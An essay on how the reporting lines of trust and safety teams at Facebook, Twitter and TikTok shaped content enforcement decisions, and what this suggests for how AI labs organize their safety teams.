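# What platform trust and safety reorganizations teach about AI lab safety reporting lines

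## What reporting lines control in platform and AI lab safety teams

Trust and safety teams at social networks, marketplaces, dating apps and online games write rules against abuse, detect violations and act on them. Over the past decade, the big social media companies have repeatedly moved these teams between government relations, legal, operations and product groups, and some companies have dissolved them. Frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models, now face the same choice about the staff who test and restrain those models. OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams several times since 2023.

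Moving a safety team to another part of a company changes its reporting line, the chain of managers who set its budget, appoint its head and can overrule it. Platforms have tried more arrangements than labs have, and for longer, so their experience may help show whether reporting lines affect how well safety work gets done. However, they never tried these arrangements under controlled conditions.

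### What the teams do

The Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA) is the field's membership body. Its *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team* starts with two jobs, policy and enforcement. Policy staff decide what counts as a threat, for example. If someone posts a threatening comment, a classifier (software that scores content for likely violations) flags it or another user reports it, and it joins a queue. A reviewer, who often works for an outside contractor, compares the comment with the policy and removes it or leaves it up. The person who posted it may appeal. Engineers build the classifiers, reporting forms and reviewers' tools. Analysts estimate how much abuse these steps miss, and a separate group answers requests from the police.

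*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites an association's estimate that more than 100,000 people do this work worldwide. For *Technology and Trust and Safety*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had the consultancy Deloitte interview 26 trust and safety leaders, whose teams ranged from 10 to 40,000 people, including contractors.

A frontier lab splits its safety work differently. Misuse safeguards teams write usage rules, build filters that block forbidden requests and close abusive accounts, so they most resemble a platform's trust and safety team. Preparedness teams test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards are strong enough. Part of that work is red teaming, which *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) describes as deliberately attacking a model before release to learn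 what it will do wrong. The closest platform counterpart to this testing is the risk review of a new feature before launch.

Alignment research, which tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend and to catch it when it doesn't, has no close counterpart at platforms, because platforms police their users while alignment researchers study the behavior of the product itself. Stamos (2026), Facebook's former security chief, similarly says in the lecture *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design* that with generative AI, the abusive "actor" may now be the AI system itself. The people in the two fields still overlap a good deal, and *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) notes that many trust and safety roles resemble jobs in responsible AI.

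### Four things a reporting line controls

A reporting line controls what bad news reaches the top, who can make decisions, who sets the team's budget and headcount, and who can remove its head. Meta, called Facebook until late 2021, provides an example of each, mostly because whistleblowers, courts and the US Senate have made so many of its internal documents public.

Bad news has to pass through managers, any of whom can soften or withhold it. According to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023), Arturo Bejar, a consultant at Instagram, emailed survey findings on harm to users directly to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021, after raising the problem with three other executives. Managers can also stop the research that produces bad news. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* describes a 2021 email in which Zuckerberg suggested that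 the company do less research on its platforms' harms.

A decision right is formal authority to make a given decision, such as removing a post or delaying a release. A departing Facebook employee wrote in the internal memo *Political Influences on Content Policy* that in July 2020 decision-makers vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations explicitly because the changes might upset political actors. A senior title does not always come with decision rights. The leaders in DSIT's interviews who had the final say over safety decisions all worked at small or medium platforms, while those at large platforms regularly needed approval from senior directors, vice presidents or the top executives.

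Executives above a safety team also control its money and staff. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran Facebook's global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for 45 people to work on young users' well-being, 20 of them engineers, as West Hawaii Today (2024) reported from court exhibits. In November Clegg made a smaller request and acknowledged that the original "was not funded", according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024). The chief operating officer had backed the plan, so access to the chief executive doesn't guarantee headcount, even with a powerful ally.

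Finally, whoever can replace the head of a team can change what the team recommends, which removes the need to overrule it. When Clegg stepped down in January 2025, Meta gave the job to Joel Kaplan. According to Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025), Kaplan had been among the strongest internal opponents of restrictions on political speech. Nobody has shown that Meta forced Clegg out, so this shows the power to appoint more than the power to dismiss.

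Different people can hold these controls. A lab's head of preparedness could report to the chief executive and have plenty of staff, but have no authority to delay a release.

### One team or many

TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* treats centralization as the first structural decision a company makes. In a centralized model, one team with a single head is responsible for the work from policy to enforcement and also advises product teams. In a dispersed model, safety staff work within business units and report to the heads of those units.

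Centralizing a safety team keeps rules consistent across products and makes one person accountable for failures, and that person may get a seat at senior meetings. But colleagues may come to see the team as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to the conversations where they design new products. Safety staff spread across product teams are already in those conversations, but they report to the person whose growth targets they may need to frustrate. Without a central team, two products at one company can also end up with separate reporting tools and separate reviewers who never talk to each other, and so reach opposite decisions about the same behavior.

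According to the association, most large technology companies have centralized their trust and safety work, though hybrids exist. In DSIT's interviews, 54% of leaders described a single centralized function. None of the functions under three years old had that form, which the researchers took as a sign that teams centralize as they mature. They may be right, but only about four of the functions were that young.

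### Who the head reports to

In centralized companies, TSPA names three usual bosses for the head of trust and safety:

- Reporting to the chief executive conventionally signals that safety is a major priority.
- Reporting to the chief operating officer can mean that the team works closely with the business, but also that safety may lose when it conflicts with revenue. TikTok had a version of this arrangement in February 2025, when its operations head oversaw the trust and safety unit, as reported by Ascott (2025), in *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*.
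- Reporting to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, can make the team more concerned with compliance and leave it without direct influence on new products.

*Advice for Building a World-Class Trust and Safety Function* (2024), by the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart, lists product, legal and operations as the three most common departments for trust and safety teams to report to. The list leaves out some important cases, such as Facebook, which put content policy and lobbying under the same executives. The article reports that trust and safety leaders warned against reporting to product because product teams exist to pursue growth. It also says that any placement can work if the leader has enough voice and authority. If that's right, decision rights matter more than where the team reports.

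All of this is practitioners' judgment. The association's account doesn't compare error rates or response times across reporting lines, and its wording is tentative ("can indicate", "may also suggest"). DSIT cautions that its 26 interviews do not represent the sector. Academic research mostly relies on interviews too. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) spoke with 47 current and former professionals, who described heavy responsibility with limited autonomy, and colleagues who regarded them as a cost center or as blockers. Shulruff and Menking say there is little empirical research on the field beyond content moderation. Their finding that staff mainly want to protect users conflicts with the conclusion of an earlier study, based on 64 interviews, that staff mainly protect their companies. Interviews are good evidence of how staff experience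 a reporting structure, but they can't establish whether it reduced the number of threats that stayed online.

### Enforcement outcomes and what they miss

That requires enforcement outcomes, the measurable results of safety work. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* warns that companies use the same names for different measures, so the definitions matter.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
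|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Number of items a company removes, restricts or labels | Whether those items broke the rules, and how many others stayed up |
| Response time | Time from a user's report to a decision | Abuse that nobody reports, and whether the decision was right |
| Share of reports upheld | Percentage of user reports that lead to action | Whether a low figure reflects poor reports or lax reviewers |
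| Error rate | Percentage of decisions that a second check finds wrong | Content that never reached a reviewer |
| Overturn rate | Percentage of decisions that the company reverses on appeal | Mistakes that users never appeal |
| Prevalence | Share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content | Harm that the rules do not cover, and rare but grave abuse |

Several of these metrics can improve while safety gets worse. Response time is mostly time spent waiting in the queue, so a company can shorten it by hiring more reviewers or by making the reporting form so tedious that fewer people complete it.

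Moderation error needs two measures. Precision is the share of the content a company acted on that broke the rules, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that the company caught. If users post 400 rule-breaking items and a filter removes 100 items, 80 of which broke the rules, its precision is 80% and its recall is 20%. A stricter filter usually catches more rule-breaking content but also wrongly removes more, and a company can reduce wrongful removals just by removing less.

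Outsiders rarely see either figure. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a case from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter to 66.6 million. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection, or wrongful blocking of innocent posts. Total appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests at least some extra wrongful blocking. Outsiders can't tell how much, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal and Meta does not publish its precision.

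Prevalence is the metric closest to the work's purpose, but it is expensive to measure because staff must review large random samples of mostly harmless content. Its definition also varies. TSPA describes it as a share of all content, while Meta uses a share of views. A share of views is a poor guide to harms like human trafficking, where offenders avoid a wide audience.

A prevalence figure can also look reassuringly small. NDTV reported that the company put bullying and harassment at 5 to 6 of every 10,000 content views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. At that rate, someone who views 2,000 items a week would see about one. Bejar's email, sent days after that quarter ended, cited a survey in which 51% of Instagram users said they had had some kind of bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. About 1% of those people reported the content to Instagram, and the company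 removed it in 2% of those cases, or for 0.02% of everyone who had a bad experience. The survey and the prevalence figure measure different things, so neither refutes the other. Bejar argued that much of the gap was conduct that broke no rule, such as the comment "Get back to the kitchen" under a 16-year-old girl's post about cars.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Even with good numbers, the effect of a reorganization is hard to isolate, because reorganizations almost always coincide with new rules, new leaders, staff cuts or outside events that could also change the figures. Twitter's mass layoffs, for instance, followed a change of owner.

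Meta's changes in early 2025 show how hard it can be to separate the effects of new leadership from those of new policy. In January the company made Kaplan its policy chief, took steps to allow more speech and ended its US fact-checking program. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had halved while the prevalence of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most areas. Kaplan's arrival might explain some of that, but so might the fact that a company that removes less makes fewer wrongful removals. And where a company narrows its rules, prevalence afterwards measures violations of the narrower rules, so it can stay flat even if users see more of the content that used to be forbidden.

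Industry-wide changes add to the problem. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies while platforms were rolling back policies. Meanwhile, the European Union and Britain were adding legal duties, which could improve enforcement at a company even if its reorganization had not.

Timing also misleads because companies often create safety teams in a crisis, when abuse or public anger is at a peak, and some of the improvement that follows would have come anyway. A reorganization may also be a symptom of a chief executive's lost interest in safety. That executive may demote the team and also stop listening to it, and not listening could do the damage even without the demotion. One vice president told DSIT's interviewers that their first chief executive had been engaged in trust and safety and the second "not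 at all", and that this made a big difference inside the company.

Two kinds of evidence are stronger. One is a comparison with a similar company that went through the same events without reorganizing, though close matches are scarce. The other is a record of who blocked a particular change and why, which can link a decision directly to a reporting line even if it doesn't show how much harm followed. The Facebook memo on political influence is evidence of the second kind, but its author was a critic of the arrangement and chose the examples.

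## Content rules under the head of government relations: Facebook

Facebook put its lobbyists and the people who wrote its content rules under the same executive. Lobbyists need the goodwill of politicians, but enforcing content rules evenly will sometimes mean acting against those politicians and their allies. *The Problem of Platform Self-control*, a book chapter Gowder wrote at the end of 2022, describes "policy" at the company as a single function that handled government relations and also developed and enforced the rules.

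### How one executive came to hold both jobs

Joel Kaplan joined Facebook in 2011 to lead its outreach in Washington, according to the BuzzFeed News investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Did Facebook Change Its Rules to Placate the Right?* He had previously been a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan*. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Mr. Joel Kaplan*, an undated speaker biography from his time as Facebook's vice president for US public policy, lists relations with lawmakers, government agencies and nonprofits but doesn't mention content rules. By June 2020, Kaplan headed a policy organization that included both the lobbyists, in public policy, and the content policy team, led by Monika Bickert.

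Much of what is known about how this worked comes from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, draft findings by staff of the US House committee that investigated the 2021 attack. The draft is labeled "for discussion purposes only", some passages rest on press reports, and two of its main witnesses on this subject, the former data scientists Dmitry Borodaenko and Tom Cunningham, were critics of the company. But it also reproduces a good deal of internal email, which is harder to dismiss.

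Committee staff wrote that Facebook had subordinated its integrity teams (the engineers and analysts who worked on abuse) to the policy organization. They called this a "clash of incentives" and thought it unusual, perhaps unique, among Facebook's peers. Product and content policy staff considered how proposed changes to the rules or the product would affect users and engagement. Public policy staff reviewed the same changes for "defensibility" and "legitimacy", which in practice meant public relations and political risk.

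An exchange from August 2020 illustrates these reviews. Integrity staff had warned that harmful political groups were growing faster than Facebook's systems could handle. Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, wrote to Andy O'Connell on the policy side about slowing that growth. O'Connell was skeptical, partly because much of the content broke no clear written rule. He also recalled an earlier case in which 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups with vaccine misinformation, and chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg had been a "hard 'no'" on limiting them. Despite the policy side's skepticism, Facebook capped invitations at 100 per user in mid-October, but it lifted the cap in December because groups were growing too slowly.

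### The "looting" post, step by step

On May 28, 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, President Trump posted on Facebook that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the same words behind a warning. Committee staff, relying partly on press reports, reconstructed what Facebook did:

1. Nobody had to detect the post. Employees, the public and Democratic lawmakers were furious about it, while the White House and its allies were already accusing Facebook of suppressing Republicans.
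2. Kaplan prepared three options for Zuckerberg. Facebook could remove the post as incitement to violence, or read it as a discussion of the state's use of force, or read it as a mere prediction. The rules allowed the last two.
3. Zuckerberg spoke to Trump by phone later that day, and they agreed that the post would stay up.
4. Trump posted again, saying that the first message was "spoken as a fact, not as a statement".
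5. Zuckerberg explained publicly that Facebook had read the post as a warning about state action, which its incitement policy permits.
6. Bickert defended the decision to angry employees. They objected, and Zuckerberg repeated Bickert's argument at a later meeting.

Zuckerberg made the decision, but the head of lobbying had framed his three options, two of which left the post alone. Employees could object only after the decision and could not appeal it to anyone else.

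Facebook's executives also gave inconsistent reasons for leaving the post up. Zuckerberg said publicly that it broke no rule, but Borodaenko remembered Bickert saying that it was newsworthy and therefore exempt from removal, like a video of police violence. A post needs an exemption only if it would otherwise have to come down. Borodaenko thought that Facebook kept looking for new justifications to avoid acting against Trump, and the two incompatible explanations fit that view. Committee staff also noticed that Trump's second message resembled Kaplan's two permissive readings. The resemblance might suggest coaching during the call, though Trump could have come up with the same excuse alone.

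### The exception for Alex Jones

A year earlier, in April 2019, Facebook was preparing to ban Alex Jones, the founder of the conspiracy site Infowars. Its policy on dangerous individuals and organizations normally also prohibited other users from praising or supporting anyone banned under it. Zuckerberg did not consider Jones a hate figure and overruled the company's experts, according to the BuzzFeed report excerpted in Political Wire's *How Facebook Went Easy On Alex Jones* (2021). Facebook banned Jones and Infowars but still allowed other users to praise them.

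Business Insider reported that a former policy employee told BuzzFeed of "having to create a new category of policy to fit what Zuckerberg wanted". A company spokesperson said that Zuckerberg had "called for a more nuanced policy and enforcement strategy". Both descriptions may be accurate. In February 2020 Facebook announced a three-tier version of the policy, and the lowest tier worked much as the Jones decision had. That tier barred militia movements and conspiracy networks from having a presence on the platform but did not explicitly forbid praise for them.

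The Jones ban provides the least evidence about the reporting line of any well-documented case. BuzzFeed's headline presented it as an example of the influence of Kaplan's team, but the intervention BuzzFeed described was Zuckerberg's, and he could have overruled the same experts whichever department they worked in.

### Strikes against right-wing publishers

Facebook's handling of fact-checks is better evidence. When independent fact-checkers rated a post false, Facebook gave the account that shared it a strike. After enough strikes, Facebook labeled the account a "repeat offender" and showed its posts to fewer people.

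In the summer of 2020, Borodaenko came across a list of political accounts that were exempt from this system. The exemption had stopped working, so about 17 politicians a day were getting strikes on Instagram for false information, when normally none did. Borodaenko then found a document listing more than 30 cases in which an account was due a strike, but public policy staff reviewed the case and removed the strike. Kaplan personally stepped in to reverse one against the right-wing commentator Charlie Kirk. Nearly all the accounts were right of center, including Donald Trump Jr., Eric Trump, PragerU, The Epoch Times and The Gateway Pundit.

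NBC had reported on similar internal documents, according to Techdirt's *Yes, Facebook Treats Trump Fans Differently* (2020). The same month, BuzzFeed reported that Facebook had fired an employee who collected evidence of preferential treatment for right-wing pages.

The political slant of the list does not by itself show bias. If right-wing pages shared more false stories, they would have had more strikes to contest, and even a neutral reviewer would have removed more strikes for them. Showing bias would require knowing how often public policy staff turned down similar requests from the left. The document does show that the company's government relations staff could cancel penalties based on outside fact-checkers' ratings, and that they did so repeatedly. The committee's account doesn't suggest that Zuckerberg had to approve each case.

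The same issue came up after Trump lost the 2020 election. Facebook did not fact-check politicians in office, and on November 17 a spokesperson said Trump's exemption would end with his term. In an internal discussion the next day, Clegg took the same view. Kaplan agreed that this was probably right under the rules but asked colleagues not to rush into a public commitment. He warned that Trump would become a repeat offender almost at once and that his posts would reach far fewer people while he still led the Republican Party. He added that not applying the fact-checking program would also cause "tremendous difficulties." Kaplan's email reads like competent political advice, which is a problem because his organization also wrote the rules.

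### Fear of political reprisal

Committee staff blamed Facebook's weak response to Stop the Steal, the movement to overturn the 2020 election result, on the company's structure and its leaders' fear that Republican politicians would accuse them of bias. Staff wrote that leaders had made exceptions for right-leaning outlets and individuals since at least 2018, and that this did more damage than the pursuit of engagement.

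The pattern may go back to 2015. According to Wired reporting that committee staff cite, Kaplan argued that year against removing a video in which Trump proposed banning Muslims from entering the United States, because he was concerned about "outrage from conservative America". According to a whistleblower's account that Gowder cites, when employees later asked why the company did nothing about misinformation from the far-right news site Breitbart, Kaplan answered, "Do you want to start a fight with Steve Bannon?"

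A less visible effect, Cunningham said, was that Facebook's policy team treated politically uneven results as a reason to reject a test for unreliable news sites, even if the test ignored politics. If more of the unreliable sites were on the right, for example, demoting them would reduce the right's traffic more. In his account, the team thus preferred "fairness in outcome" over "fairness in decision-making". He had seen a dozen proposals for measuring content quality weakened or dropped, either for this reason or because nobody could present them as what users wanted.

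But the policy team had a reasonable argument. If half the country believes a platform is rigged, the platform can lose those users, and Gowder notes that many people on the right left Twitter for Parler and Gab because they believed Twitter was censoring them. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organizations, told the committee that banning false claims about the election would have meant silencing a huge part of the political right. He said this even though he had pressed the company to act faster against Stop the Steal groups.

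Facebook counted 321 of those groups between election day and the end of November 2020 and acted against 43, or about 13%. It had no rule against claims that the election was stolen, so moderators could act only after a group had collected strikes for other violations. It is unclear how far the lobbying side was responsible for that gap. When the head of the Civic Integrity team proposed studying the problem, Rosen, who was on the product side, refused, reportedly saying that a study would only "create momentum and expectation for action".

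Committee staff also tested the Republican complaint that Facebook suppressed conservatives. From October 2020 until the attack, Trump accounted for 47% of Facebook's top-ten posts by impressions. Right-leaning posts made the daily top ten three times as often as all others combined. These figures count against a claim of wholesale suppression, but they measure popularity and cannot show whether Facebook applied its rules evenly.

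Committee staff described Twitter as "paralyzed" by fear too, and linked that fear to Twitter's refusal to adopt a policy against coded incitement.

### Requests to break up the policy organization

Facebook employees identified the conflict of interest and proposed a remedy. In June 2020, after the looting post, Kaushik Iyer, an engineering director, wrote to colleagues that the company should split Kaplan's organization so that the people deciding on content would have different incentives from the lobbyists. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Civic Integrity, also suggested that public policy and content policy should "live in separate orgs". Rosen later told Chakrabarti that such talk was inappropriate for a leader at the company.

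Executives knew this opinion was common. Talking points prepared for Sandberg that September listed "continued requests to 'break up' the policy org" as a topic to watch out for. In December, Cunningham wrote in a farewell note that the company could easily make its content policy process independent but instead sent decisions through its public policy team.

Facebook responded to this kind of criticism by saying that many teams weigh in on big decisions. They did, as in the exchange over group invitations, but the criticism was about who could block a measure. According to the committee's draft, public policy had final approval over Civic Integrity's work. If one team can stop a proposal, that team's incentives matter most, even if ten teams comment on it.

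### Would separation work?

Gowder explains why a company might want to restrict its own choices. A senator might threaten to punish Facebook with a new law. Passing the law would take a lot of effort and might fail, but making the threat takes very little. If executives respond by going easy on the senator's allies, the threat has worked, even if the senator never meant to carry it out. The senator has less reason to make the threat if rule enforcement belongs to someone who can't give in.

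Several Republican bills to remove platforms' legal protection for hosting users' posts died in committees that Republicans controlled, which fits the idea that the threats were partly bluff. Gowder acknowledges that the bills may instead have died because the threats had already worked. The network security company Cloudflare may be a better example of how a company's discretion invites pressure. After it dropped two extremist sites, it reported a dramatic increase in authoritarian governments asking it to drop human rights organizations, often using the company's own words.

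Gowder proposes keeping lobbyists away from both writing and enforcing the rules. Finance has precedents, such as the US law that bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to companies they audit.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, makes a similar proposal for different reasons. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that platforms make far too many decisions for anyone to review each one like a court case. She calls giving every user an appeal "accountability theatre" because it corrects decisions on single posts without fixing the system that caused the errors. She thinks regulators should look instead at choices made before posts are reviewed, including how a company organizes its staff. She proposes, among other things, separating the people who enforce the rules from departments with conflicting motives. Under that arrangement, Facebook's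 lobbyists could still have complained about Charlie Kirk's strike, but they could not have removed it.

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, was unimpressed by the article as a whole. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick argues that most of its reforms are modest and that other scholars had already proposed them. The new element is a government agency to enforce them, which Klonick considers dangerous where speech is concerned. More scrutiny may also produce more behavior that is only for show, and Klonick cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that making factory workers easier to observe can lead them to hide what they do.

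Klonick's main objection has more force if a regulator orders the split of Kaplan's organization. Separation is meant to protect enforcement from politicians, and an agency that answers to politicians could bring the same pressure back in. Facebook could have split the organization on its own, and then the objection would not apply.

Ari Waldman, who reviewed an early version of Douek's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, admired it but worried about "managerialism and performative theatre", where a company builds compliance structures that change little. At Facebook, that could mean giving content policy its own vice president and budget while still sending the hard cases to Zuckerberg. Gowder concedes that an independent enforcer leaves a similar problem, because the chief executive then has to be kept from interfering with the enforcer. Skeptics have said the same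 of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's content decisions.

### January 2025

In early January 2025 Kaplan replaced Clegg at Meta, and within about a week the company changed much of its approach to speech. It ended its US fact-checking program, brought political content back into users' feeds and moved content moderation teams from California to Texas, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. It also sharply reduced automated detection and demotion, according to *Content Moderation Futures*. Zuckerberg announced the changes in an Instagram video, and Kaplan, who in 2020 had reversed a strike issued under the fact-checking program, explained them on "Fox and Friends".

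Meta said the Texas move was meant to counter the perception that Californian bias shaped its moderation. Platformer pointed out that Meta had always had moderators in Texas, and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, set the policies. Relocating people doesn't change who writes their rules or who can overrule them. The move is close to what Waldman meant by theatre, except that it was aimed at the political right.

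Meta found only that prevalence stayed largely unchanged in "most areas" in early 2025. It could still have risen in individual categories, and increases in violent content and bullying would be plausible. With less automated detection, Meta depends more on users to report what they see, and Bejar's survey had already shown that they rarely do. Reports are especially scarce in groups whose members enjoy the material. In 2020, Facebook staff noticed that the groups that worried them most produced very few reports, probably because the members were so alike.

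### How much the reporting line explains

Journalists have tended to concentrate on Kaplan. Benjamin Wofford's 2022 Wired profile, which he discussed with Hendrix in *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World* (2022), was subtitled "How one man came to rule political speech on Facebook". But several former employees told the committee that Zuckerberg was happy with what Kaplan did, and that the attention on Kaplan diverted responsibility from Zuckerberg.

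Separating Facebook's lobbyists from content policy would not have changed Zuckerberg's own concern about engagement. In April 2020 he considered a plan to demote posts in proportion to the likelihood that they broke a rule, so that a post with a 10% chance of being hate speech would lose 10% of its distribution. Facebook required 95% precision for automatic removal, and one employee wrote that the software caught about 1% of hate speech at that level. Demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech. Zuckerberg at first limited the measure because it might reduce engagement, and later allowed it at full strength only for emergencies.

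On the evening of January 6, 2021, while police were still restoring order at the Capitol, Zuckerberg held a call with Sandberg, Kaplan and Clegg, according to Fortune (2022). Facebook went on to ban Trump. Kaplan had been in the same circle of advisers seven months earlier, when Facebook left the looting post up, and the company had not split its policy organization in between. But the political situation had changed. A mob had attacked Congress, and Democrats were about to take over the White House. Facebook loosened its content rules in January 2025, just before Trump returned to office. Enforcement seems to have followed power in Washington, which is what one would expect when lobbyists help set the rules. But one would expect the same under a chief executive who worries about Washington, regardless of who reports to whom.

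The two explanations can be told apart in cases too small for Zuckerberg's attention. The 30-odd cancelled strikes are the best American example. Gowder cites similar allegations from India, where a senior policy official reportedly intervened in enforcement to protect the governing party. In Brazil, an in-house expert who had once worked for an ally of President Jair Bolsonaro reportedly refused to let colleagues remove one of Bolsonaro's speeches. These are allegations from press reports, and they all concern one company with one chief executive. Still, they describe staff using the powers of their positions, apparently without needing an order from Zuckerberg.

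The reporting line probably explains much of Facebook's routine leniency but little of its most famous decisions. A separate head of content policy could have refused to cancel the strikes and could have recommended that Zuckerberg remove the looting post. Zuckerberg might well have left it up anyway, since he had already overruled his experts on Alex Jones.

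## Safety teams under legal, operations or the chief executive: Twitter and TikTok

Facebook's internal critics wanted the people who wrote its content rules to stop sharing a boss with its lobbyists. At Twitter, the top lawyer, Vijaya Gadde, oversaw both the content rules and the lobbyists, although having a lawyer in charge of the rules made them look more separate from lobbying. In late 2020, Twitter hesitated over violent political speech much as Facebook did.

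### What Twitter's legal chief controlled

Gadde became Twitter's general counsel in 2013 and was chief legal officer from 2018 until October 2022. In *Written Statement of Vijaya Gadde* (2023), she told a House committee that the teams reporting to her included legal, trust and safety, public policy, corporate security and compliance. Rule-writing was therefore only partly separate from lobbying. Unlike under Kaplan, lobbyists did not run the rule-writers, but both groups reported to Gadde, who was one level below chief executive Jack Dorsey.

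Dorsey had the final word on product and strategy but left the rules largely to Gadde, according to Fortune (2020). Gadde could also win arguments for policies that cost the company money. In 2019 she proposed that Twitter stop selling political ads, which no other major American platform had done. The head of trust and safety was among her allies, and Dorsey had doubts but agreed within days, according to an article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council.

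Del Harvey, the vice president for trust and safety, worked under Gadde. The January 6th Committee's *Deposition of J. Smith* (2022), the sworn testimony of a former senior specialist on Twitter's safety policy team, gives the fullest description of how decisions moved between them. The team wrote the rules on violence, abuse and privacy and judged the hardest cases, but it could only recommend action. A manager approved routine decisions, and Harvey approved the more sensitive ones. Cases involving prominent politicians went to Gadde. Trump was the only head of state for whom any action also needed Dorsey's approval. Staff could not open the internal records of Trump's account, and trying to do so set off an alarm.

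Twitter's lobbyists got involved in individual cases. The witness recalled a tweet by Senator Tom Cotton that the safety policy team had found broke Twitter's rules. Public policy staff contacted Cotton's office, then asked colleagues whether he could delete part of the tweet and post it again. The question went up to the head of legal, and the tweet stayed up without a warning. The witness's attorney stopped her from describing the legal reasoning, so it is unclear how much the lobbyists influenced the result.

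The team also had little influence over engineers, who were not among the groups Gadde listed. Staff had to scroll through pages of notes and count an account's strikes by hand, which led to mistakes. They asked for better tools but rarely got them. This seems to fit TSPA's warning that a safety team under the general counsel may lack influence over products, though many teams in other departments also wait a long time for engineers.

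### The coded incitement policy

In the first presidential debate, at the end of September 2020, Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by". Twitter's lawyers asked the safety policy team to write a rule for such language in case he used it on the platform. The company was revising its incitement rules, and staff doubted that the existing ones covered indirect incitement.

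The draft covered phrases that could be calls to violence in context, such as "locked and loaded", "1776" and "Civil War part 2". Because so much depended on context, only the safety policy team would judge these tweets. The team recommended acting against a tweet without giving its author a strike, since users did not know about the rule.

In early November a bot collected more than 500 tweets containing the phrases. The team normally reviewed perhaps five tweets a day, but staff around the world worked through these and judged that the vast majority broke the draft rule. One tweet asked who was ready for civil war and said the Proud Boys were standing by.

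The team took these results to Harvey on November 9, according to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, though the witness gave less definite dates. The witness told Harvey that people would start shooting each other if the tweets stayed up. Harvey refused to approve the policy, saying that someone "locked and loaded" might be at home, ready to defend themselves. The witness, who had read perhaps hundreds of the tweets, had seen no such pattern and said Harvey offered no data of her own.

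Harvey preferred broader guidance on post-election protests, which treated a few of the phrases as wishes of harm. This guidance covered less than the draft, but carried a harsher penalty because a violation earned a strike. Staff kept asking how to handle what it left out, until their manager replied that Twitter had no coded incitement policy, "full stop". Twitter later gave the committee a timeline in which the November guidance permitted action on such tweets. The witness testified that this was inaccurate and that Harvey had told her not to act on them.

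On December 29, Navaroli wrote to a senior colleague that she was worried about January 4 to 6, when armed groups were due to gather in Washington. The team raised the policy again on January 5. According to *Written Testimony of Anika Collier Navaroli* (Navaroli, 2023), a colleague asked management whether someone would have to get shot before staff could take down tweets. The team's manager was away after a death in the family, and a director on the European team ran the meeting and repeated the self-defense argument. For decisions after she went to bed, the director referred staff to a manager who had been at Twitter for about a month and had no training in the policies.

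On the morning of January 6, the witness found that her manager had permanently suspended a user under the policy that supposedly did not exist, for what looked to her like jokes. After the crowd broke into the Capitol, the manager told two employees to stop the insurrection and find grounds to suspend Trump. They asked which tweets crossed the line, and the manager shrugged. So they wrote the enforcement guidance themselves, relying heavily on the November draft. Twitter's operations staff also listed phrases for aggressive enforcement that day, including "locked and loaded".

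Trump's own suspension was just as improvised. On January 8, Gadde told employees that Trump had not broken enough rules to merit a permanent ban, according to The Washington Post's *Twitter lawyer long weighed safety, free speech. Then Musk called her out* (2022). Harvey suggested waiting until he broke the rules again. By then, staff had written a second memo recommending a ban because users were responding to Trump with the same language as before the attack. The memo reached Dorsey, and Twitter banned Trump that day.

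### Why Harvey refused

This account comes mostly from people who lost the argument. J. Smith and Anika Collier Navaroli are almost certainly the same person, since the committee's draft cites a continuation of Smith's deposition under Navaroli's name. Their testimony therefore shouldn't count twice. But committee staff also interviewed a second former employee, and the spreadsheet and internal messages support much of the chronology.

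Harvey's reason has some merit, because "locked and loaded" is a common idiom and the suspension over jokes on January 6 showed how a vague rule can go wrong. But the draft required staff to read each tweet in context, and the team routinely wrote exceptions into its guidance. Harvey could have asked for an exception for self-defense and approved the rest.

The witness thought the real motive was fear that Republicans would accuse Twitter of bias. That summer Harvey had approved a detailed guide to handling threats during the Black Lives Matter protests, and the obvious difference in November was that many of the tweets came from the president's supporters. Harvey had also been lenient with Trump before. When Trump told several congresswomen of color to go back where they came from, the team recommended a warning, because Twitter's own guidance listed that phrase as abuse. Harvey wrote a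 competing assessment, suggesting Trump might have meant that they should learn about politics abroad and bring the lessons home.

But Twitter was not always lenient toward the right. Early in the pandemic it removed calls to protest against Covid restrictions, and the witness herself spent weeks persuading executives to allow them. On October 14, 2020, the company blocked links to New York Post articles about Hunter Biden's laptop under its policy on hacked materials. It reversed the policy within 24 hours, but the Post could not use its account normally for two weeks. Executives who cared most about not offending Republicans would probably have done neither. The outcry over the block may have made Harvey more cautious a few weeks later, though that is a guess.

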